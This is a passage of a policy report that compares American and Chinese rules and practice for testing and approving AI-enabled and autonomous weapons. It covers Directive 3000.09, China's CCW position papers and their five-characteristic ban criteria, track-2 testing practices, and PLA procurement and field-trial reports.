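Such a contract would require the contractor to set alarm thresholds and a response to low confidence, but the buyer would still have to define a fault and specify the mix of test conditions and the highest acceptable failure rate. Comparing rival systems would also require a common set of test data. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Research on traceability techniques for deep learning algorithms based on standard datasets* that engineers still lack effective ways to calibrate measurements of the output of deep-learning detectors. They propose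 a framework based on standard datasets, using ship detection in radar images as their example.

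## How American assurance practice compares

American rules name the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon, whereas China's public procurement glossary refers only to a "prescribed authority". The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2023 to replace a 2012 version. It binds the whole department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. The department's guidebook on testing these weapons is only advisory. The policy behind both documents was changing quickly in late 2026.

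### Two approvals for an autonomous weapon

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further help from an operator. Such a weapon normally needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve fielding. The deputy secretary may waive the reviews for an urgent military need, according to Breaking Defense.

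The directive requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work against an enemy who adapts and uses realistic countermeasures. The weapon must also keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further input from an operator. The directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient, and it leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to the under secretary of defense for research and engineering.

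Many weapons with learned components do not need these approvals. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It also exempts supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. A missile that uses a learned recogniser to follow a tank that an operator has chosen therefore goes through ordinary approval, even though the recogniser might switch to the wrong vehicle in flight.

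The boundary is sometimes unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, they may or may not still be attacking the group the operator selected. Whether the swarm needs senior approval could depend on the answer.

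The Pentagon publishes its rules for reviewing autonomous weapons but few of its decisions. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet required the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Pentagon has not said which weapons it has reviewed since, so outsiders can't tell whether senior officials have ever refused one.

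### What the Air Force lacked in 2023

The National Academies study for the US Air Force found a large gap between policy and practice. In its chapter *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), the committee concluded that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI and keeping it working in service. The few examples the committee knew of, such as Project Maven, which applies AI to surveillance images, were cases of AI added to systems already in the field.

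Part of the problem was the traditional order of tests. Developmental tests check whether an aircraft meets its technical specifications, and operational tests then check whether ordinary crews can use it to carry out a mission. An AI model is repeatedly trained, tested and retrained, so the two stages overlap. The committee found no clear line between them and no formal guidance on AI from the Pentagon's operational test office. An official from that office told the committee that the office still had to work out how much testing a learning system needed.

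The committee also said that retraining would require an aircraft to record its sensor data in a usable form and send it to a training centre, which would then have to test the new model under both old and new conditions. Units near the front might lack the bandwidth to send the data and have to retrain models themselves. The committee wanted a short operational test, or "mini-OT", before each substantial update to weapons and other critical systems went into service. This test could take place in a digital twin or another realistic simulation.

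One developer working on Maven had already cut the time needed to evaluate a model from months to hours by using test data withheld from the model's makers. Faster evaluation would help with frequent updates, but the testing tools were mostly for image recognition and measured a model's accuracy in isolation. They could not show how a whole weapon would behave.

Some of the missing guidance has since appeared. In December 2024, the operational test office issued DoD Manual 5000.101, which covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing, which comes earlier, and is mainly for government test teams that are independent of the developer.

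The guidebook lists many of the difficulties Chinese engineers describe, including untestable requirements, poor data and opaque components. It also notes that responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester when no operator is in continuous control.

Its recommended methods include several that Chinese researchers have proposed too:

- Assurance cases resemble the safety cases in CICC's functional safety standard.
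- Runtime assurance relies on safeguards such as monitors and backup controllers.
- Cognitive instrumentation records what happens inside the system's decision process, so that testers can see more than the final action.
- Task-based certification approves a system for particular tasks instead of everything it might do.

The guidebook does not cover software that only advises people. A program that recommends targets to an officer would need other guidance, although a bad recommendation could lead to the same mistaken attack as an autonomous drone's error. The guidebook also assigns no duties to any office, so its publication does not show that test teams follow it.

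### A smaller test office and faster approvals

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves operational test plans for major weapons programmes and judges whether their tests were realistic enough. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, about half its previous staff. Directive 3000.09 still gives the office the same duties, including setting standards for testing changes to autonomous weapons and for collecting data after fielding. A smaller staff will find it harder to examine each programme closely, but the cut alone is not evidence that any particular weapon received a worse test.

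The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to a Washington Post report relayed by RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet.

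The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI but also for more testing capacity. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, and a plan for computing resources was to include an AI test range if money was available. Contracts or other measures must also ensure that no company can materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This matters for retraining, because a supplier that updated its model without telling the government could make earlier test results useless.

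The political argument is mainly over whether moving faster will weaken testing and human judgment. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego said he had warned against any revision that shortened testing or weakened human judgment over the use of force. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) said that a Pentagon AI memo from January had apparently removed the requirement for such judgment. By contrast, the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a bill in June that, if enacted, would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

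To speed up approval, Hegseth's memo of 28 September on counter-drone weapons requires approvers to accept relevant test results from other parts of the department and issue interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version followed in November.

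Reusing test results saves time without losing evidence if the second use resembles the first. It is riskier for a learned recogniser, because a unit in the Arctic might rely on tests done in a desert. The memo requires another safety review only if a material change creates new risk, so a move from desert to snow would lead to one only if approvers treated it as such a change.

Two days later Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Project Agincourt, the effort to set it up, has until 1 October 2027 to establish a path to the command. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the project's lead office will probably handle technology development and developmental testing, while a joint task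 force handles operational testing, training and deployment. This could bring troops into testing earlier, but it also gives the organisations that want to field the weapons a large role in judging them. The plans were still developing on 2 December, when Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported new deadlines set by the project's leaders.

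The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, gave a rare look at American practice when it surveyed officials from ten military AI projects for an audit. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and four said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The division that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. The sample was small, ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, but the answers show that American practice can fall well short of published policy.

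### The two systems side by side

The table compares American rules and guidance with what public documents show about China. The last column lists what remains unknown about Chinese practice.

| Point | United States | China | Unknown in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse | Any of three senior officials, unless the weapon is exempt or has a waiver | Reviewers at state appraisal and a "prescribed authority" at fielding finalization | Who holds that authority, and whether learned components need extra approval |
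| Independence of testers | A separate operational test office, with about half its former staff | Test and appraisal institutions organise the official performance tests | How far developers and buyers influence the results |
| Public rules | A binding directive and an advisory guidebook | Some general GJB standards, and voluntary standards for learning systems | Whether secret GJB standards cover machine learning |
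| Retrained models | New senior review if the change goes beyond what officials approved | Version control and an assessment of each change | How much retraining triggers a new appraisal |
| Simulation | The guidebook recommends extensive use together with live tests | Many proposals and some demonstrations | How much a simulated success counts towards approval |
| Adversarial testing | Tests must include realistic countermeasures | Opposing forces in operational tests, and optional attacks in CICC's standard | Whether official tests attack the trained network itself |
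| Legal review | The department's General Counsel coordinates it for weapons under senior review | No public procedure clearly identified | Who reviews legality, when, and with what test data |
| Published results | Some test reports and audits, but no list of senior reviews | Research papers and occasional news reports of trials | Scores, failures and refusals in official tests |

The written rules differ most clearly on changes to an approved weapon. China's GJB 5235A does not list new enemy behaviour, such as repainting vehicles, among the causes for a software change. The American directive covers changes in the enemy's expected countermeasures, as well as in algorithms, missions, environments and targets. If any of these changes enough to fall outside the earlier approval, the modified weapon needs both senior approvals again.

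The directive does not define how large a difference must be to count as substantial, so American officials also have to interpret the rule. Like the Chinese rules on design changes, the directive requires no new review if only the enemy changes. In that case it relies on monitoring to show when a changed environment calls for more tests, but officials from three of the GAO's ten projects could not say whether there would be continuous monitoring.

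Where China has published no rule, it could have a classified one stricter than the American directive, or none at all, so the lack of a published rule is not evidence that safeguards are missing. Publication is still useful, because it allowed the GAO and senators to compare the Pentagon's behaviour with its promises.

### What Chinese authors want to copy

Chinese researchers have studied American practice as a model for testing weapons in general. In *Evolution and Enlightenment of the U.S. Military Equipment T&E Theory*, a paper for a December 2022 conference, Yang, He and colleagues at the Xi'an Research Institute of High-Tech trace the history of American testing from artillery trials in the early 1900s. They draw three lessons for China, none specific to autonomous weapons.

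Yang and colleagues' first recommendation is that China's military leadership plan test resources centrally, much as the Pentagon does. The American services built more than 80 ranges after the 1940s, and many duplicated one another. In 2003 the Pentagon created a centre to coordinate test resources and kept 24 key ranges. Yang and colleagues argue that separate investment by China's services and departments leaves facilities scattered and incompatible. Liang and colleagues made the same complaint about Chinese facilities for testing swarms.

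The paper also recommends bringing combat conditions into development tests, which Americans call "shift left" because it moves work earlier on a project's timeline. In China, research departments or industry usually run the performance tests, mostly in laboratories, so some faults appear only in the operational test and delay approval. But realistic conditions are expensive, so Yang and colleagues would use them early only to test qualities closely related to combat.

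A simplified example shows why being selective makes sense. Suppose a fault takes ten months to fix if testers find it in the operational test, but two months if they find it during development. An early test under combat conditions takes one month and finds the fault, if there is one, 80% of the time. If p is the probability that the weapon has the fault, the average delays are:

Without the early test: 10p months

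With the early test: 1 + p(0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10) = 1 + 3.6p months

The early test saves time if p is above about 16%. At 50%, it reduces the average delay from 5 months to 2.8. At 5%, it increases the delay from 0.5 months to about 1.2. A target recogniser's response to new camouflage is a good candidate for early testing, while a well-understood engine may not be.

The third recommendation is to make operational tests more independent. China had established a special department to manage testing, but Yang and colleagues write that the departments that develop and produce equipment are still important participants in both performance and operational tests. They praise the American principle of checks and balances, under which the operational test office is separate from the people buying the weapon and answers directly to the defence secretary. Hegseth cut that office less than three years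 after the conference.

The paper also describes a standard American way to calculate a weapon's effectiveness, called ADC:

E = A × D × C

A is availability, D is dependability during the mission and C is capability. The full method uses tables of probabilities for different states of the equipment, but the simplest case multiplies just three probabilities. If a drone is ready 90% of the time, keeps working through 95% of missions and completes its task 90% of the time when it keeps working, its effectiveness is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 77%.

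A learned component makes C, the drone's rate of success at its task, hard to establish. If new camouflage reduces C to 40%, the drone's effectiveness falls to 34%, even though its availability and dependability are unchanged. The American formula is useful for combining results, but Chinese testers would still need a credible value of C for each kind of enemy behaviour.

### Whether less testing makes China faster

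Public sources do not show whether China fields autonomous weapons faster because it tests them less. Answering that would require the start and fielding dates of comparable Chinese and American weapons and the length of their tests, which are not public for learned components. NSPM-11 comes close to claiming that China gains time this way when it says that America's competitors deploy AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but it offers no evidence. If China did field a weapon sooner, the reason could also be greater factory capacity, steadier funding or a simpler design.

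By contrast, China has added an operational test to its formal process, and units also assess equipment in service. This does not prove that every programme completes these stages properly. Brookings' warning about rushed deployment describes a risk, not an observed case.

American experience also suggests that much of the delay comes from outside the test range. The counter-drone memo is meant to remove four obstacles: permission to operate and connect systems, access to radio frequencies, safety reviews and legal reviews. A country could speed up all four without running fewer trials. Interim approvals, by contrast, put a weapon into service before all the evidence or documentation is complete.

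The opposing view is that weak testing will slow China down or make its weapons dangerous. Yang and colleagues describe faults that appear late and delay approval, which directly supports the first claim, although they give no figures and write about weapons in general. Bresnick's 2024 study also cites Chinese writers who fear that soldiers would not use systems they did not trust. Fielding a weapon quickly provides little advantage if units leave it in storage.

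The danger of fielding inadequately tested weapons is plausible but hard to document. Gallego (2026) warned that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded American systems to cause an incident that could lead a host country to restrict US access to bases or airspace. Similarly, an enemy that found a blind spot in a Chinese recogniser could use it to cause an attack on civilians or friendly troops. The near collision in the 82nd Group Army's trial happened during testing, so it does not show that the PLA fielded a dangerous weapon after inadequate tests.

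The harm from weak testing also depends on the weapon. If a cheap reconnaissance drone fails one time in ten, its users can send another and give the developer the recordings. They would learn quickly, perhaps faster than on a test range. A missile that mistakes a passenger ship for a warship one time in 1,000 could cause a disaster before anyone had enough data to notice the problem.

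## Testing and reliability in China's diplomatic papers

China has no known public counterpart to the American directive on autonomous weapons. Its clearest official statements are in papers written for other governments, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that may cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. These papers propose international rules, usually for "countries" in general, and do not set requirements for the PLA.

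### What China has asked for since 2021

In the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called on countries to improve the "security, reliability and manageability" of AI and their ability to assess it. The ministry said weapons "must be under human control" and people should be able to suspend them at any time. It also wanted countries to train operators and avoid the "premature use" of technologies that may have serious consequences. It did not explain how to tell when use is premature, which a test would have to establish.

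A second position paper followed in November 2022. China Justice Observer's *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI's Military Applications* (2022) lists as the first highlight the danger that misused AI could violate human rights and disrupt legal systems.

In May 2024 China told the United Nations that there was "considerable uncertainty" about whether existing humanitarian law was adequate for lethal autonomous weapons. Among other things, it doubted whether these weapons could tell targets apart and make proportional decisions on a battlefield. Tests could help answer that question, but China asked only for "effective preventive measures". In the same UN document, 14 mostly Latin American signatories described a draft treaty that would require rigorous testing so that people could understand, explain and predict what a weapon does.

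China's most direct call for testing came in April 2025, when its Ministry of Foreign Affairs proposed a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*. Under such a system, a drone that chooses its own targets might need a much longer trial than one that only takes photographs. The ministry did not define the levels or say who would run the tests, and it left domestic rules to each country.

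The arms-control white paper that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in November 2025 comes closest of these texts to describing China's own programmes. A passage on how China builds its forces refers to the need for a "quality control system and risk response mechanism", but the wording does not make clear whether either already exists. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW in the same month, does not discuss testing.

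Chinese officials have repeated the demand for human control more consistently than any other demand. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs included it in a UN statement in October 2024, and the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, repeated it in March 2026, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI.

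Small differences between the English versions probably mean little. The April 2025 submission calls for AI that is "secure, reliable, and controllable" in one place and for "safety, reliability, and controllability" in another, but the Chinese word 安全 can mean either safety or security.

### The line between unacceptable and acceptable weapons

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) comes closest to something a tester could use. It would prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by treaty, as an earlier CCW protocol prohibits blinding lasers, and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics. The last two columns of the table are illustrations and do not come from the paper.

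| Characteristic | Meaning in the paper | What a tester could check | A weapon that would not meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive or other means to kill | The payload | An unarmed drone that finds targets for others |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Every point at which a person can act | One that asks for a single confirmation on the way |
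| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Whether it obeys orders to stop, with and without jamming | One with a stop command that works only when nobody jams it |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Its response to soldiers, civilians and ambulances | One that spares most civilians but attacks many by mistake |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | Its behaviour before and after use, compared with written forecasts | One whose network never changes in service |

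China proposed the prohibition for weapons with "all of the five characteristics", so a weapon lacking any one of them would not be covered. The paper adds that the characteristics are "not limited to" these five. That could allow other governments to propose a broader ban, but if a weapon must have every characteristic on the list, each addition makes the ban narrower. Chinese experts at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy seem to read the list as cumulative. In the center's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), they write that unacceptable weapons should "meet, but not be limited to" the five.

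An acceptable weapon can be highly autonomous, but it must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend it "at any time". It must also be reliable and able to comply with humanitarian law, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Many weapons are neither acceptable nor covered by the ban. For example, a drone that can recognise its targets but that nobody can recall lacks one of the characteristics needed for the ban, yet it is not acceptable either. The paper does not explain what should happen to such a weapon.

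Taken literally, a requirement that humans be able to stop a weapon "at any time" would also rule out most missiles. If a missile flies at 300 metres per second and a stop order takes 1.5 seconds to reach it and take effect, nobody can stop the missile in its last 450 metres. A usable requirement would need a deadline for stop orders, such as ten seconds before impact, and a minimum success rate under jamming.

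In a European proposal from the same year, Finland, France, Germany and four other countries proposed outlawing lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. Under that rule, a tester would not have to show that a weapon was indiscriminate or that it evolved.

### Testing whether a weapon evolves

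The 2022 paper encourages "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution", which suggests that its drafters knew testers could not yet apply these two characteristics. To meet the evolution characteristic, a weapon must learn by itself from its surroundings, the learning must expand what it can do, and the expansion must exceed human expectations.

Testers can check the first part by comparing copies of the network's weights from before and after a mission. If the copies are identical, the weights did not change, but the weapon might store experience elsewhere, for example in a map of places where it previously found targets. Testers would have to compare that memory too.

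For the second part, testers could run the same scenarios before and after a period of use. A drone that learned to follow trucks more closely has improved an existing ability, while one that started following ambulances without being trained to has arguably gained a new one.

Expectations are the hardest part to test, because the paper does not specify whose expectations count. A designer may foresee behaviour that surprises the soldier using the weapon. The CISS glossary instead uses "exceeding human prediction", which is easier to test because someone can write down a prediction beforehand.

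Suppose a drone recognises 80% of trucks, and its developers predict that a month of learning will raise this to between 82% and 88%. If it reaches 97%, it has exceeded their prediction. But if they had predicted between 50% and 100%, the same result would have been within the expected range. Testers would therefore have to reject vague forecasts, or a developer could avoid the criterion by claiming to know too little to make a narrower prediction.

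If the drone's accuracy fell to 40%, that would be far outside the forecast and much more dangerous than a rise to 97%. But the paper's wording does not seem to cover such a fall, because the drone would not have expanded its capabilities. A better criterion would cover any large unforeseen change.

A single before-and-after comparison also covers only one set of experiences the drone might learn from. To test the learning process, engineers could give 299 copies of the drone different simulated experiences, drawn at random. If none of the copies developed an unexpected ability, the engineers could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such experiences would produce one. This assurance would not hold if an enemy staged misleading scenes for the drone to learn from.

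### A frozen network and one that learns in the field

A weapon whose learned model is frozen would not meet the criterion on evolution, because it does not learn after it leaves the factory. A lethal drone that works without people, cannot be stopped and attacks everything that moves would have only four of the five characteristics if its model were frozen, so the prohibition proposed for a new treaty would not cover it. Its use would still violate humanitarian law, which China accepts as binding on all such weapons.

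Freezing the weights does not make a weapon predictable either, because a frozen recogniser or swarm can still meet a situation that nobody foresaw.

It is less clear whether retraining between missions counts as learning "autonomously". It does not if engineers choose the new pictures, retrain the network and test it before release, but it arguably does if a computer at the base does all this automatically every night, even though the network's weights don't change during each flight.

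A drone that updates its own weights in the field could meet the 2022 paper's criterion on evolution and still avoid the ban if an operator can recall it. To count as acceptable, it would also have to be reliable and manageable. Its reliability may change with every update, so a test before the mission would not show that it stays reliable. The makers could limit how much the weights can change, or have the drone return to its approved version when a monitor detects a problem. The paper requires neither and lets each country decide on its own measures.

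Weapons whose learned components are frozen before use therefore escape the prohibition most easily, although most of the difficulties Chinese engineers describe in testing learned components also apply to them.

### An unofficial agreement on how to test

Experts from China and other countries have agreed on much more detailed practices outside official talks. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington, summarises a white paper that American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed after nearly two years of discussion. Earlier meetings in the dialogue included academics and former officials from the United States and China, and an international delegation with members from Europe, Asia and Russia. Participants' backgrounds ranged from military service and intelligence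 to computer science and law.

The experts listed 22 practices for testing military AI. Several address problems that China's diplomatic papers leave open:

- Test data should come from conditions as close as possible to those expected in use.
- Plans should state how much testing will take place in simulation and how testers will validate it, especially where an enemy will try to deceive the system.
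- Testers should assess the whole weapon as well as its parts.
- Someone should look for new hazards before a system moves to a new setting, or when its surroundings change significantly.
- Testers should check whether systems already in service still meet their goals.
- Governments should publish parts of their approach to testing.

The search for new hazards would include the possibility that an enemy repaints its vehicles. The experts also wanted tests to produce evidence for legal reviews, and they advised caution until governments have more experience with these weapons.

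The participants in this "track 2" dialogue did not negotiate for their governments, so the white paper is not binding and is not Chinese policy. It contains no pass marks, and under some of its practices governments would only have to "consider" something. It does show that Chinese and American experts could agree on what good testing involves, including publication, which would be the largest change from China's present behaviour.

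### Votes and signatures

China has joined consensus decisions and abstained in 2025 and 2026 when states voted on a faster route to binding rules. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), by Gerald Mako for the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, reports the 2025 vote. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* reports the 2026 vote.

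| Date | Decision | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | UN resolution urging states to complete the elements of an instrument | Abstained | 156 in favour; the United States and Russia against |
| September 2026 | CCW expert group's final report, with elements of an instrument | Joined the consensus | Adopted |
| October 2026 | UN resolution calling for negotiations | Abstained | 163 in favour, 5 against, 9 abstentions |
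| November 2026 | CCW mandate to develop an instrument within two years | Joined the consensus | Adopted |

A United Nations transcript records that the expert group agreed on the elements "without prejudging" whether they would become binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the November mandate also leaves this open. Any of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision, so joining the consensus shows that China found the text acceptable, but not that it actively supported it. Activists quoted in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

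Neither report of the two abstentions includes an explanation from China, but China's general position suggests one. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs told the UN in October 2025 that China supported negotiating a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature". China wants agreement on definitions first and has warned that moving the talks to other forums could undo the progress made in the CCW.

China also declined to join a separate declaration on responsible military AI, as did the United States, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China's reason is unclear.

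### Commitments or room to manoeuvre

There is a reasonable case for taking the papers seriously. China has asked for human control every year since 2021, and PLA Daily makes a similar argument to PLA officers about who should command. China has also questioned whether existing law is enough, and a government that wanted no new rules would have little reason to do so. As a party to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, China already has a legal duty to review new weapons.

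Mako reads the same papers as requiring China to give up little. He argues that the five cumulative criteria exclude many of the autonomous weapons China is developing, and that "appropriate" human involvement can mean a person who watches and may intervene but need not approve each attack. The CISS glossary interprets "meaningful human control", which it says is not an official military term, as human confirmation at critical points, including before a strike. A drone that attacks unless someone stops it would not meet that standard but could satisfy the 2022 paper.

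Mako adds that China, like other major powers, reveals very little about its legal reviews of weapons. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described China's position to AFP as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

Mako's reading explains the details better, particularly the requirement that a weapon have all five characteristics. Chinese officials may still be sincere about human control, since few commanders want a weapon they cannot stop. But a commitment to reliability that specifies no failure rate, test or outside check would not oblige the PLA to reject any weapon it wanted to field.

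China could be more specific in the CCW talks, which are due to run until 2028. It could propose the evaluation criteria for autonomy and evolution that it encouraged in 2022, or accept that a weapon nobody can stop should be illegal whether or not it learns.

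## What open sources show about actual certification

China's promises of reliable weapons would be easier to judge if the PLA published even one decision to approve or refuse an autonomous weapon. A useful record would name the weapon and the body that decided, and give the criteria, the test results and any conditions, such as minimum visibility. The announcements, test-unit papers and press reports described so far contain no such record. Company filings and individual contract notices are more likely to contain one, but whether they do is an open question.

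China's civil aviation authority does name drones that it approves. Shenzhen Government Online's *China's 1st certified unmanned helicopter made in Shenzhen* (2025) reports that the authority granted United Aircraft's TD550D a type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design. EHang described its application for the EH216-S drone in an account relayed by DRONE.jp. The authority accepted the application in January 2021. More than 30 months later, EHang said it had resolved all the substantive issues, after work on batteries, materials, strength, software, data links and the ground station.

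Outsiders can learn which drone the authority approved, when, and roughly what the maker had to demonstrate. They don't learn the test scores, and a certificate for a self-flying aircraft doesn't show that the aircraft contains a learned component. Even so, no known PLA announcement about an autonomous weapon gives this much detail.

### The nearest military records

Papers from test units come fairly close to describing actual certification. Zhong and colleagues tried their digital platform on a real item of equipment, but in their abstract they do not name the model or report whether the equipment passed.

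Some blank forms are also public, including NUAA's template for a quality analysis report (质量分析报告). It has headings for the equipment's purpose, development and test verification, and a signature page for those who write, check and approve the report. A completed report on a drone with a learned recogniser might list the tests performed, but the report's role in official appraisal is unclear. The template also includes the principle of first-attempt success (一次成功), which suits a rocket launch better than a network that developers improve by retraining it repeatedly.

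An article about a conventional gun indicates how large a target was used in its approval test. PLA Daily (2020) reported that a brigade of the 74th Group Army fired 20 rounds from a new truck-mounted gun less than a month after receiving it, and only two hit. The maker's technicians pointed out that the brigade was firing at extreme range in extreme weather, at a target a quarter the size of the one used in the type-approval firing. They expected good results if the brigade made the task easier.

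The brigade's leaders kept all the conditions the same the next day because they wanted data close to what combat would produce. The battalion commander traced the misses to a step in which the crew checked the aim by hand. He proposed dropping it, although it also protected against firing outside safe limits.

Two hits in 20 is compatible with a true hit rate of about 1% to 32%, so it is a poor estimate of the gun's accuracy. But it does show that an approval test can be much easier than a unit's first serious exercise. A learned recogniser could have the same problem, because a target that covers a quarter as much of an image leaves the network a quarter as many pixels to work with.

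### What the PLA has asked companies to build

Purchase requests offer a different kind of evidence, because the PLA writes them itself. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to pick these out of a larger collection, then reviewed many by hand. The study covers software for commanders, sensors, communications, surveillance and targeting. They found no requests for major weapons and left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later papers.

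Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think these were probably trial purchases or prototypes. The deadlines cover the delivery of a product or a piece of research, and any approval for service could come later. They are therefore not evidence of hasty approval, even when compared with EHang's 30 months.

A short contract limits how much live evidence a supplier can provide. Flying four missions a day for six months would produce about 720 missions. If all of them succeeded, testers could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 240.

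Some requests contain figures that a buyer could check. Several were for cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million. To confirm this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 30 million captures without an error. They could reach that number by running recorded images through the software, but not by test-firing missiles.

Another request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Under CICC's testing standard, 21 aircraft already count as a very large swarm.

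The PLA also asked for evaluation tools:

- A request for deepfake detection included four detection models and three benchmark datasets.
- Another sought to use AI to stress-test encryption and measure its performance.
- Two requests concerned quantum computing, one for testing whether encryption could resist it and the other for measuring its software.

These requests show that the PLA pays for ways to evaluate software. The study mentions no comparable request for tools to test a weapon's target recogniser, but weapons programmes may order them through classified contracts.

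Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the PLA adopted anything the projects produced, and had no information on how the products performed in tests. The requests have also gone offline, and the study omits references to individual documents because of their sensitivity. Other researchers therefore can't easily check the examples or trace a request to a contract and an acceptance test.

### Two PLA Daily reports from 2026

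On 20 April 2026, PLA Daily described a trial in which a deputy brigade commander in the 82nd Group Army tested uncrewed mine-clearing equipment himself. The equipment had trouble communicating in complex terrain and working with crewed vehicles. The manufacturer had expected flat ground, but the test site was covered with barbed wire, obstacles and trenches. Takshashila Institution's *Clean, Intelligent and Information-Based* translates parts of the article.

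One of the manufacturer's technicians quietly asked the officer to "ease up". The officer thought that equipment that falls short should go back for improvement. He warned that lowering the standard to pass a test could lead to defeat and get soldiers killed. The article also mentioned people who had been punished for enjoying lavish meals with factory staff and ignoring substandard equipment.

This account can be read as evidence that the PLA's testing has improved, since an officer insisted on realistic conditions, the test exposed faults, and the PLA had punished people who deliberately overlooked problems. It also gives reason for doubt, because the technician evidently thought it worth asking for a favour, earlier inspectors had granted such favours, and the newspaper still saw a need to teach officers to refuse. The Takshashila Institution leans towards the second reading and infers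 that the PLA has probably deployed equipment that did not meet combat standards.

The article can support both because it is about one officer whom the editors want others to imitate. Presenting good examples for units to copy is one of PLA Daily's core functions, according to the Strategic Studies Institute's *The PLA’s Joint Operations Training Reform Remains in an Exploratory Phase*. If the editors would have printed the story whether one trial in ten was lax or nine in ten, readers can't use it to estimate how common lax trials are.

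The article reports that inspectors had overlooked poor equipment, which supports the sceptical reading of past inspections. The evidence for that reading is much weaker for current tests of uncrewed systems. To judge those tests, outsiders would need to know how many systems the PLA tests in a year and how many it sends back.

A second PLA Daily article, dated 18 May by the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, was about equipment that units already had. According to The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China’s rapid weapon development?* (2026), the article warned that some units had limited trust in their systems and coordinated poorly with them, while others kept new equipment locked away as "treasured assets". PLA Daily did not name the units or say how common these problems were. Tiền Phong and The Star both rely on this article, so their reports count as one piece of evidence.

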